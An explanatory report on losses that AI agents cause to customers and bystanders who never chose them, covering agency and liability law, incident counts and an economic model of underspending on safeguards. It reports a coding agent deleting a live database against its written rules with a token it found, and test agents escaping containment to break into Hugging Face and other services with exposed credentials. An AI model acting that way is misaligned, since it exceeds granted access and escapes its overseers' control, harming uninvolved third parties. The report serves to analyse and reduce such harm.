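# Harms to third parties who never consented to an AI agent's involvement

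## What counts as harm to someone who never agreed to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as changing data, sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step human approval. Businesses use agents to deal with customers, process refunds, write software and handle internal paperwork. When an agent makes a mistake, the business that chose it may lose money, but so may the business's customers, those customers' own customers, and strangers, none of whom had a say in the choice. Lawyers and economists have long studied similar losses, such as when a truck hits a passing car, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI agents.

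*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed uses of the word "agent" and found no widely accepted definition. It quotes OpenAI, which describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines agents by a language model's direction of its own process and tool use. Action is the part that matters for the question of who gets hurt. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a paper from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), also uses action to distinguish agents, which sense, decide and act, from today's chatbots, which mainly generate responses. The CMA describes most current business use as cautious and narrow in scope, with frequent handovers to human staff.

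### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only through a person. Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that this passivity limits the damage, because a human has to interpret the text and act on it. That person is a last chance to catch the error, though people often miss it. When an AI agent acts without that check, the error goes straight into a database, a bank account or somebody's inbox.

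A hypothetical clinic puts a booking agent in charge of its diary and tells it to free up slots held by patients who are not coming. One Friday, a software update leaves the "confirmed" field blank in every record, and the agent treats each blank as a refusal. By Monday morning, it has cancelled 400 appointments and deleted the referral notes attached to them. It has also sent every patient a phone number for rebooking, but one digit is wrong and the number belongs to a florist.

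A receptionist could have misread the same field, but would have made perhaps a dozen calls before somebody objected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws a similar comparison between a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order, and an agent that repeats the order until someone stops it.

An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts the tools that connect agents to other software into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, called action tools. Without action tools, an agent that makes a mistake can mislead people but cannot itself alter anything. The clinic's agent could delete referral notes only because someone had given its account permission to delete them. Stein collected 177,436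 publicly posted tools and estimated that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, which do not measure how often a tool was run, and about 90% of downloads were for software work, so it describes programmers' use much better than clinics'.

Being permitted to do something also differs from being instructed to do it. Nobody at the clinic had told the agent whether to cancel when a field was blank. Riedl and Desai point out that this problem is familiar in both law and computer science, since no one can list every constraint in advance. The law lets human agents do what they can reasonably understand their task to require and holds them personally liable if they go further, a penalty that software does not face. Riedl and Desai add that computer scientists have mostly modelled the user and the agent, and have neglected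 the outsiders whom the law of agency also considers.

### The chain of parties

At least two companies supply the clinic's agent. A model provider makes the AI model on which the agent runs. A tool vendor, here a scheduling-software company, builds that model into a product and connects it to diaries and messaging. The clinic is the deploying firm, the business that uses the agent in its own operations or services.

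Then come the buyers. Patients buy from the clinic directly. So does a haulage company, which sends its drivers there for the medical examinations they need to keep driving. The haulage company delivers flour to a bakery, and when three drivers miss their examinations the flour does not arrive. The longest line of dealings therefore runs:

model provider → tool vendor → clinic → haulage company → bakery

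The patients, the haulage company and the bakery are downstream customers. Each buys from the deploying firm or from one of its customers, and none of them chose the agent. The florist is a bystander, someone outside this chain of customers whom the agent harms. "Third party" covers both downstream customers and bystanders.

Real chains involve more parties than the clinic's. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the Taskforce's list of participants: data providers, developers of the underlying models, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the think tank Interface, calls this a "many hands" problem, in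 which an injured person struggles to prove that any one contributor caused the harm. At the clinic, the vendor's update blanked the field, the provider's model drew the wrong inference from it, and the clinic granted the right to delete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, so outsiders have trouble tracing a harm to a particular design choice.

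The clinic cannot avoid responsibility to consumers by blaming the agent's supplier. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. According to *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a summary of the guidance by the law firm Lewis Silkin, a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Because this is consumer law, it helps the patients but does little for a haulage company, a bakery or a florist.

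A third party harmed by an AI agent may not learn whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell which account is behind it.

### Three ways of not consenting

Some of the patients did not know that the clinic had an agent and assumed that the receptionist sent the messages. Interface treats this as an accountability problem, because people who do not know that an agent has harmed them cannot hold anyone to account. Telling people about the agent would solve this problem. Lewis Silkin reports that the CMA asks firms in its guidance to be open about their agents, particularly where the use of AI might surprise customers.

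Other patients knew about the agent but had no alternative. Theirs may be the only clinic within an hour's drive, or every clinic nearby may have bought the same scheduling product. Even patients who can choose between products can have less choice than it seems, because many agents run on the same few models, as Stein notes, and a fault in a widely used model carries over to every agent built on it. A notice doesn't help these patients, who need a real option, such as a phone line answered by a person.

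Neither the florist nor the bakery, which knows only its haulier, had any dealings with the clinic. They would never see a notice on the clinic's website, and they aren't customers who could take their business elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives a more everyday case, in which a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. The person who needs a remedy is often not the person who gave the agent its permissions.

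The bakery and the florist never accepted a firm's terms of service, so the firm cannot defend itself against them by pointing out that its customers did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that a contract allocates risk between its parties, and that someone outside it has only the common law, and perhaps not even that.

The reply is stronger against the patients, but still weak. They may have accepted the terms before the clinic had an agent. Even if the terms say "we use AI agents to manage bookings", "AI agent" has no settled meaning, so the line could describe a system that suggests slots to a receptionist or one that can delete 400 records over a weekend. Even people who operate agents misjudge them. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what their agents could do, and some misunderstood when a human had to take over.

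A diligent patient would struggle to find out more. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers, and recorded which controls were clear to a reader. The agent's use of tools was clear in 40 documents. The points at which someone could stop the agent were clear in 6, the means of recovering from a wrong action in 2, and a way for an affected person to challenge an action in 1. Shi and DiFranzo chose these technical and policy documents for their detail, so a clinic's terms probably reveal less. A firm may have controls that it does not publish, but a patient cannot base consent on them.

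The economist Steven Shavell made the same point about restaurants in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Diners may know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning without knowing which kitchens are dirty. In a sense they accept the risk by eating out, but Shavell concluded that courts in such a case should not let the restaurant defend itself by arguing that the diner had assumed the risk. A patient who knows that booking agents sometimes fail, but not how this clinic has set up its own, is in much the same position.

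Real consent is still possible. If a clinic told patients plainly what its agent could do and offered a human-run alternative on the same terms, it could reasonably claim that those who stayed with the agent had agreed to it. A ticked box at registration is not nearly enough to show consent.

### Costs, care and fault

Economists use the word externality for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the idea to agents, counting harm to anyone who was not party to the delegation. The haulier's idle lorries and the florist's lost orders are therefore externalities, unless the clinic pays for them. The clinic's own empty rooms on Monday don't count, because the clinic chose the agent.

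The size of these harms depends partly on the clinic's safeguards. Economists call this care, meaning what a firm spends to make harm less likely or smaller. The clinic could have tested the agent on last year's diary, denied it permission to delete, kept backups, or required a person to approve any batch of more than twenty cancellations. Shi and DiFranzo note that a check is too late once the message has gone out, and that constant requests for approval can wear people down until they agree out of habit.

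It also depends on the activity level, meaning how much the firm uses the agent, such as whether it manages one diary or twelve, and whether it handles only bookings or billing too. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, uses driving to explain how activity differs from care. How fast to travel is a question of care, while whether to drive at all is a question of activity. Even careful drivers have more accidents the more they drive.

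Courts mainly use one of two rules to decide who pays for accidents. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If the clinic had done all the testing that could reasonably be expected and the agent had still cancelled the drivers' examinations, the haulage company would bear its own loss under negligence, but the clinic would pay under strict liability. Shavell writes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. What counts as reasonable care changes over time. According to Interface, courts look to industry standards, research and official guidance, and nobody has yet clearly adapted those standards to agents.

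### Customers and outsiders

Shavell also separates accidents by whether the victim is a stranger or a customer. A stranger might have their car damaged by the truck of a firm they never dealt with, while a customer might have their home flooded when a water heater they bought bursts. At the clinic, the patients and the haulage company resemble the buyer of the heater, and the florist resembles the owner of the car. A series of sales connects the bakery to the clinic, but it is also a stranger by the test in Shavell's 1980 article, which describes strangers as people with "no market relationship with sellers". The distinction matters because customers who can see a risk may refuse to pay full price, but strangers can't respond this way because they aren't buying anything from the seller.

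### Physical harm, lost data and lost money

The clinic example involves several kinds of loss. A patient whose infected wound goes unchecked suffers physical harm. The deleted referral notes are a data loss, a term that also covers the exposure of private records. Stein mentions real agents that have deleted data and exposed it. The haulage company, the bakery and the florist have lost only money. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from an injury to the claimant's body or damage to the claimant's property. The infected patient's lost wages are not pure economic loss, because they result from a physical injury.

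English law, for example, treats these losses very differently. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary of the Taskforce's work, harm that is nobody's fault usually stays with the person who suffers it. Strict liability can arise where a defective product causes death, personal injury or damage to private property, but for AI this probably matters only where the system is inside a physical product such as a household appliance, and a booking agent is not. Purely financial loss is harder to recover, even where someone was careless. The Taskforce's January 2026 draft found no liability for economic harm without a "special relationship" between the parties, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* reports. This relationship does not require a contract, but it usually rests on one party having assumed responsibility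 towards the other, as an adviser may towards someone who relies on the advice. The clinic assumed no responsibility towards the florist, whose number its agent gave out by mistake. An agent that handles diaries, messages and payments will seldom physically injure anyone, and most of the harm it can do to a stranger is financial.

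## What harms have AI agents done to outsiders so far?

### PocketOS and the missing bookings

The best-documented case so far resembles the clinic's. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account of what went wrong, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

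The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. To do so, it used a token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete data at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent sent one command, which by Crane's account took nine seconds to delete both the live data and the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

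PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion they made on the company's dashboard, but no time if software sent the command directly. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the option was not obvious to customers creating a token. A narrower token or a delay would have saved the data without relying on the agent to follow its rules.

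Crane also published the agent's explanation, which listed the rules it had broken, and called it a confession. The explanation is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain itself writes a plausible account afterward.

Judging by Crane's account, the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane, writing on the Saturday, put it on the previous afternoon and one day after Railway's 23 April announcement. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), an entry in a public collection of reports on harm from AI, gives the date as Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday.

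Many accounts mention 30 hours, and the meaning of that figure has also changed in retelling. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported this as a 30-hour outage, but PocketOS was already running again when Crane wrote. It was using the three-month-old copy, with large gaps that lasted until the Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

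On that Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from the moment he and Crane connected, ABC News reported (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway turned out to keep separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

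Other customers could not count on the same result. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume to the same command and asked for help on Railway's support forum. A Railway employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane's post, by contrast, drew more than 6.8 million views by Leib's count. Publicity may have helped PocketOS, but two cases are too few to show that it did.

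### Who paid for the lost Saturday

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Every booking from the previous three months was missing. Staff rebuilt what they could by hand from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and Crane spent all day helping them. PocketOS's newest clients had disappeared from its database, but the payment processor Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the billing records alone to take weeks to sort out, although Sunday's recovery presumably shortened that job.

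The recovery could not undo Saturday's losses. The rental companies had paid staff to do emergency work and may have lost rentals. The drivers had lost time, and some perhaps a trip. Both groups are downstream customers, and the drivers are two steps away from the firm that used the agent. Crane wrote that the failure "cascaded down to people who had no idea any of it was possible". He did not say how many drivers were affected or estimate what the day cost his clients, and neither his post nor Abdelwahab's mentions compensating them.

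The companies closer to the agent were harmed less. PocketOS's founder lost a weekend, and the company lost some of its reputation. Railway paid for the recovery and then changed its system to delay all deletions by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and nobody has recorded a loss to either beyond bad publicity.

Computing reported that critics on social media blamed Crane for trusting an agent with critical work at all. Crane told Leib that he had thought the company was protected and that he would keep using AI every day. In the economists' terms, the incident led to more care, at least at Railway, but did not change PocketOS's activity level.

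The evidence here relies heavily on Crane, the only source for what happened to the drivers and rental companies. He was angry with Railway and wanted his data back when he wrote. Railway's account supports his on the deletion and corrects it on the backups, but Railway could not see what happened at the rental counters. Still, Crane had little to gain by inventing stranded customers, since they were his customers' customers and their trouble reflected badly on him.

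### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, with reduced safety restrictions. Agents running on them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the model provider and the deploying firm. Hugging Face was a bystander in this incident, neither a customer nor a participant in the test.

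The agents entered through weaknesses in how the platform processed uploaded data, then used credentials they found inside to get further in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials belonging to the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

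The tampering that Hugging Face looked for would have been much worse than what it found, because a corrupted model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. The known harm was mostly the work of responding. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the matter to the police. It also had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The safeguards on the commercial AI models it first tried blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines instead.

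Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. This takes each user little effort, but the total across the platform could be large, and nobody has tallied it.

At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using OpenAI's talk at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked. OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind the attack only when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials. It disclosed this on 21 July. A bystander is in a weak position if even the agent's operator cannot tell it who did the damage.

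### Other services the agents reached

A week later, OpenAI disclosed more victims. HCAMag's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident* reports, quoting OpenAI's update, that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services with credentials they found exposed on the internet. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the remaining two. The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services* adds that the agents had accessed a few more accounts during other tests.

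OpenAI did not name the services. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source who identified one as Modal, a company that rents out computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal replied that its platform was sound and that a customer had left a service open for anyone to use. If so, the agents harmed one of Modal's customers on their way to somebody else. The customer was careless to leave the service open but, like Hugging Face, had no say in OpenAI's test.

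Quartz also reports that OpenAI said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, but smaller incidents kept appearing. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts on 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the platform. The researchers and OpenAI saw no evidence that this was part of the July attack or that the files had helped the agents break into the platform. OpenAI had already disclosed one part of that day's activity, the theft of a user's credential.

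Outsiders also traced activity on a disused German wiki and on RubyGems, a library of shared software packages, to OpenAI's agents. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible for the RubyGems activity only after an AI safety group had found it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical review, the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

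Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not suing OpenAI over the breach but asked it to publish complete records of what the agents had done, so that researchers would not have to rely on the company's summary, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build new security tools. Delangue called the breach the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and a problem for the whole field. Some security researchers saw ordinary human error in a badly isolated test, which would make a general programme to build such tools harder to justify.

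Neither the request for full records nor the request for computing power would compensate the people who had to replace their tokens, the holders of the two accounts that the agents took over in May, or Modal's customer. Full records might at least let some of them find out what happened. The computing power would go to people building defences, most of whom did not suffer the losses.

### How common is such harm?

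Nobody has a reliable count of the harms AI agents have done to outsiders. The two best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, depend heavily on news stories. As a result, they tend to include incidents that journalists find striking, and they can repeat errors in the reporting.

The PocketOS case is a useful check on incident databases because its facts are now fairly clear. The AI Incident Database's report reproduces a press article from before the data was recovered, so it gives the wrong date and describes the company rebuilding its bookings by hand for weeks. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has an AI-written summary that mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery. Both overstate how much data PocketOS finally lost, and neither gives a figure for what the drivers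 and rental companies lost.

The OECD entry lists who was harmed, with separate labels for businesses and consumers. None of the other sources comes as close to separating harm to outsiders from harm to the firm itself. But an AI model assigned the labels, and they don't show how the loss was divided or whether the "business" was PocketOS or its clients. The monitor also includes events that harmed nobody, so a simple count of its entries will include some warnings as well as accidents. For example, the OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) classes a security company's research on AI agents as a "hazard" but notes that it describes no actual harm.

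Most of the other figures come from companies that sell protection against such failures or other software for managing AI. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera, sorts thousands of public reports. Adversa AI, another security vendor, kept a much stricter list of coding agents that destroyed data. Channel Dive reports an analysis by StackGen, which sells software for running computer operations. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed business decision-makers with support from Rubrik, the security company in the OECD's "hazard" entry. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey of British firms. The technology site TechRadar tagged that article with the name of Dataiku, an AI software company that was probably behind the survey.

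The largest number comes from a different source, a September 2026 Axios story by Madison Mills about incidents at AI companies themselves. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays its findings.

| Source | Who produced the figure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | Cyera (vendor) | 7,246 public reports, September 2023 to May 2026 | 188 cases of harm with no outside attacker |
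| Adversa AI | Adversa AI (vendor) | Coding agents that destroyed data, over 14 months | 9 cases |
| Channel Dive | StackGen (vendor) | Almost 180,000 public records | At least 9 cases of agents destroying data or systems since last year |
| Economist Enterprise | Research firm, with a vendor's support | More than 800 business decision-makers | 98% of organisations had a disruptive agent incident |
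| Cawley | Probably Dataiku (vendor) | UK firms | Over half had a "rogue" agent that affected the business or its customers |
| Marcus, citing Axios | Journalists | Incidents at AI companies | Tens of thousands, most not known to have caused real-world harm |

None of these totals separates harm to outsiders from harm to the firm. The British survey includes harm to customers, but its category, "the business or its customers", combines firms that wasted their own money with firms that stranded their clients.

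A vendor's interest in a large number is a reason to check how it defines its terms, though it doesn't make the number wrong. If 98% of organisations have had a "disruptive" incident, the word must cover many incidents that never reached a customer or a newspaper. Adversa AI's nine cases are solid because each was documented publicly, but for the same reason they must be a small part of the total.

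### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev describe their method in more detail than the others. They gathered reports from the AI Incident Database, the OECD, safety research, the security press and online forums. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, cleaned and sorted the reports, and people then reviewed the results. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

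The published breakdown lists 59 cases of agents exceeding their access, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage". These add up to 218, which matches neither total. Some cases may appear under two headings, or the breakdown may include some attacks, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

Their definition also limits what can be learned from the 188 cases about third parties. It covers "direct organizational harm", so an outsider's loss counts only if an organisation was harmed too. The categories give a rough idea of who else may have been harmed. The 19 financial cases are by definition losses to the agent's own user, such as runaway computing bills. The 65 deletions include the one at PocketOS, where the loss spread to customers, but also cases where people lost the contents of their own hard drives. Outsiders are more likely to have been harmed in the 22 exposures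 and the 30 service disruptions, which include robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to tell how many of these cases hurt anyone outside the firm.

Some of the examples are doubtful. Halamish and Tokarev include the exposure of 3.7 million customer records at Sears Home Services, an American repair company, but they describe a badly secured database behind a chatbot, and no agent had to take any action for the records to leak. Several other examples are complaints that individual users posted about a coding tool. The entry on PocketOS still lists some data as permanently lost, although Railway had restored it a month earlier.

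The study found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents in business. But more agents would cause more accidents even if each one were as safe as before, and journalists and programmers had also become more eager to report such cases. Without knowing how many agents were in use, nobody can tell from these counts whether individual agents were becoming more dangerous.

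The counts also overlap, so they don't confirm each other. The PocketOS incident appears in the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and Cyera's study, and Channel Dive opens its report on StackGen's figures with it. One of Adversa AI's nine cases involves a software company's production database and is very likely the same incident. Adding the totals would count it several times.

The Axios figure is vague but hard to dismiss. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, reasonably asks about the others. If the total were 20,000 and, purely for illustration, one in a hundred had hurt somebody, that would be 200 harmful incidents, more than all of Cyera's 188. Some of the other incidents may also have caused harm that nobody has reported to OpenAI, which had to learn about Hugging Face and RubyGems from other people.

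### Losses that leave no record

These counts can include a customer's loss only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI agent and makes it public. The drivers at the rental counters could see only that their bookings were missing. Their rental companies could see that PocketOS had failed. Only PocketOS knew from the start that an agent was the cause, and the public knows because Crane chose to write about it.

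He had good reasons to write, since he needed Railway's help and believed that two suppliers were at fault. A firm that had set up its own agent badly would have less to gain from telling anyone. A firm whose agent harmed only its customers, and left its own records intact, would have much less reason to come forward. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent firms that were victims themselves and had somebody else to blame.

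Destruction is also easier to report than inconvenience. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the reported loss of a finished season and months of work, which mainly harmed the people who had given the agent access. Such a loss makes a better headline than a few hundred customers each losing a morning, but the customers' combined loss may be just as large, and they had no choice about the agent's involvement.

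Private accounts suggest that many incidents go unpublished. Herb Sutter, a programmer known for his work on C++, writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people across companies and industries about agents that deleted live data or acted after being told to do nothing. People with bad experiences are the most likely to tell him, so his accounts can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Halamish and Tokarev also expect data exposures to be heavily underreported, since a firm may contain a leak quietly or never notice it.

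Better reporting by firms would still leave a gap, because a firm knows far more about its own losses than about its customers'. Crane could list the rental companies' troubles because he spent Saturday on them, but he could not say how many drivers gave up and went home. The surveys have the same limit because they questioned businesses. Harm further down the chain can't be traced at all. For example, a bakery whose flour never came would blame the haulier and have no reason to suspect a clinic's booking agent.

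## Why might a firm spend too little on safeguards?

The bakery blames its haulier, so it will never bill the clinic, which therefore has no financial reason to prevent another missed delivery. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in car crashes, pollution and faulty goods. Their standard model compares what a firm spends on preventing accidents when it counts only its own losses with what it would spend if it counted everyone's.

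### The standard accident model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets out a compact version. A firm spends x dollars on safeguards, and p(x) is the probability that an accident happens anyway. Spending more makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the last, because a sensible firm buys the most effective safeguards first. An accident does H dollars of harm to other people. The total cost to society is the cost of the safeguards plus the expected harm:

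x + p(x)H

The best level of spending minimizes the combined cost of safeguards and expected harm. It usually leaves some risk, since at some point another dollar of testing prevents less than a dollar of harm.

The firm does a different sum, because it pays for all of the safeguards but perhaps only some of the harm. If s is the share of harm paid, meaning the fraction of the harm it causes that a firm expects to pay for, the firm minimises:

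x + p(x)sH

When s is 1, the two sums are identical, so a firm that cares only about its own money makes the choice that is best for everyone. When s is lower, the firm spends less on safeguards.

Some invented numbers give a sense of how much less. Suppose a firm's agent might fail badly once in the coming year and do $1,000,000 of harm to third parties. Without safeguards the chance of this is 10%, and each $20,000 of spending removes about 63% of whatever risk remains:

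p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x/20,000)

The first dollar spent on safeguards prevents $5 of expected harm. The return falls steadily until, at about $32,200, one more dollar prevents only $1 of expected harm. The total cost to society is lowest if the firm stops there. That total is about $52,200, including $20,000 of expected harm from the remaining 2% risk.

Now suppose that victims who suffered 60% of the harm trace it to the firm and seek compensation, and that they recover half their losses. The firm then pays for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the harm. The first dollar of safeguards still prevents $5 of harm, but it saves the firm only $1.50. The firm stops spending at about $8,100, which leaves a 6.7% risk and a total cost of about $74,800.

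| Share of harm paid (s) | Firm spends | Risk of the accident | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,200 | 2.0% | $52,200 |
| 0.75 | $26,400 | 2.7% | $53,100 |
| 0.5 | $18,300 | 4.0% | $58,300 |
| 0.3 | $8,100 | 6.7% | $74,800 |
| 0.2 or less | nothing | 10.0% | $100,000 |

The firm with s = 0.3 expects to pay victims $20,000, the same amount as if s were 1, because it has more accidents but pays less for each. Its whole gain is the $24,100 it saves on safeguards. Third parties bear an expected $46,700 in uncompensated losses.

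A firm that pays for three-quarters of the harm costs society only about $900 more than one that pays for all of it. Most of the waste comes at the bottom of the table, where s is lowest. The law always lets firms avoid paying for some of the harm, so the case for serious underspending depends on s being low, perhaps below a half.

The bottom row depends on the shape of the curve. At s = 0.2, the first dollar spent on safeguards saves the firm exactly one dollar, so it has no reason to spend anything. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses a curve on which the first few cents are extremely effective, so a firm with anything at stake always takes some care. That seems more realistic for AI agents, since refusing an agent permission to delete records costs almost nothing.

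Firms also have losses of their own to avoid. If the same failure would cost the firm $200,000 directly, then with s = 0.3 it has $500,000 at stake and spends about $18,300. That is more than twice the $8,100 it would spend without the direct loss, but still too little, because the best amount has risen to about $35,800. PocketOS had a strong reason to protect its database because its business depended on it. An owner has no such reason to guard against failures that leave its own records intact and upset only other people.

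### Too many agents, as well as too little care

A low s can also lead a firm to use an agent it should do without. Suppose the agent would save the firm $40,000 a year but cost society $52,200 even with the best safeguards. The firm should not use it. But a firm with s = 0.3 expects to pay only $28,100 for safeguards and compensation together, so it uses the agent anyway, and the total cost is $74,800.

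These figures assume strict liability. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can make full care more attractive, because a firm that takes it owes nothing. If courts expect the best amount, $32,200, a firm with s = 0.3 still takes less care, because that costs it $28,100 in total, the same as under strict liability. But once s rises above about 0.37, full care becomes cheaper, and the firm's spending on safeguards jumps from about $12,200 to $32,200.

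Negligence can lose this advantage. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) points out that a careless firm can often defend itself by showing that the accident would have happened even with reasonable care. If courts always accept that defence, the firm pays only for the extra accidents its carelessness caused, and the jump disappears. Where firms escape because victims don't find or sue them, negligence then gives no more reason for care than strict liability does.

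### Why the share falls below one

A firm pays for a harm only if somebody connects the harm to an agent and the agent to the firm. The bakery never connects its harm to an agent. Hugging Face knew that an agent had broken in, but not whose it was. If 40% of the harm is never traced to the firm, and courts award victims no more than they lost, then s, the amount the firm pays as a share of the harm, cannot exceed 0.6. Larger awards to the known victims could raise s further, but would not compensate the others.

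Detailed logs of an AI agent's actions help a firm find faults, but they also help people harmed by the agent to prove their case. A firm that expects nobody to trace a harm without its logs has a reason to keep poor ones. Good logs can also clear an innocent firm, so firms don't always benefit from keeping poor ones.

Many victims who know what happened will still not sue. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain that victims sue only when their loss exceeds the cost of suing, and that firms take less care as a result. If a booking agent costs 400 patients $150 each, the total loss is $60,000, but no patient will pay a lawyer to recover $150. A single haulage company that lost $60,000 might well sue. Because agents repeat their mistakes quickly, small losses spread across many people may be more typical of them than of human clerks.

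Some losses bring no compensation even when the victim sues. The florist, for instance, would probably recover nothing under English law because the loss was purely financial. Injured people do better, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite research finding that most victims of nonfatal injuries do not recover their full losses. These gaps affect which safeguards a firm buys as well as how much it spends. A firm that faces claims over leaked records but not over wrong messages will encrypt its records and leave the messages unchecked.

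Liability caps limit how much a firm can owe. Caps in contracts bind only the parties, but caps in statutes can also limit what third parties recover. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe a Florida case in which 65 homeowners could together recover no more than $100,000 from a government body because their claims came from a single incident. An AI agent's error can likewise harm many people in one incident, and under this type of cap the firm owes nothing more for additional victims once the limit is reached.

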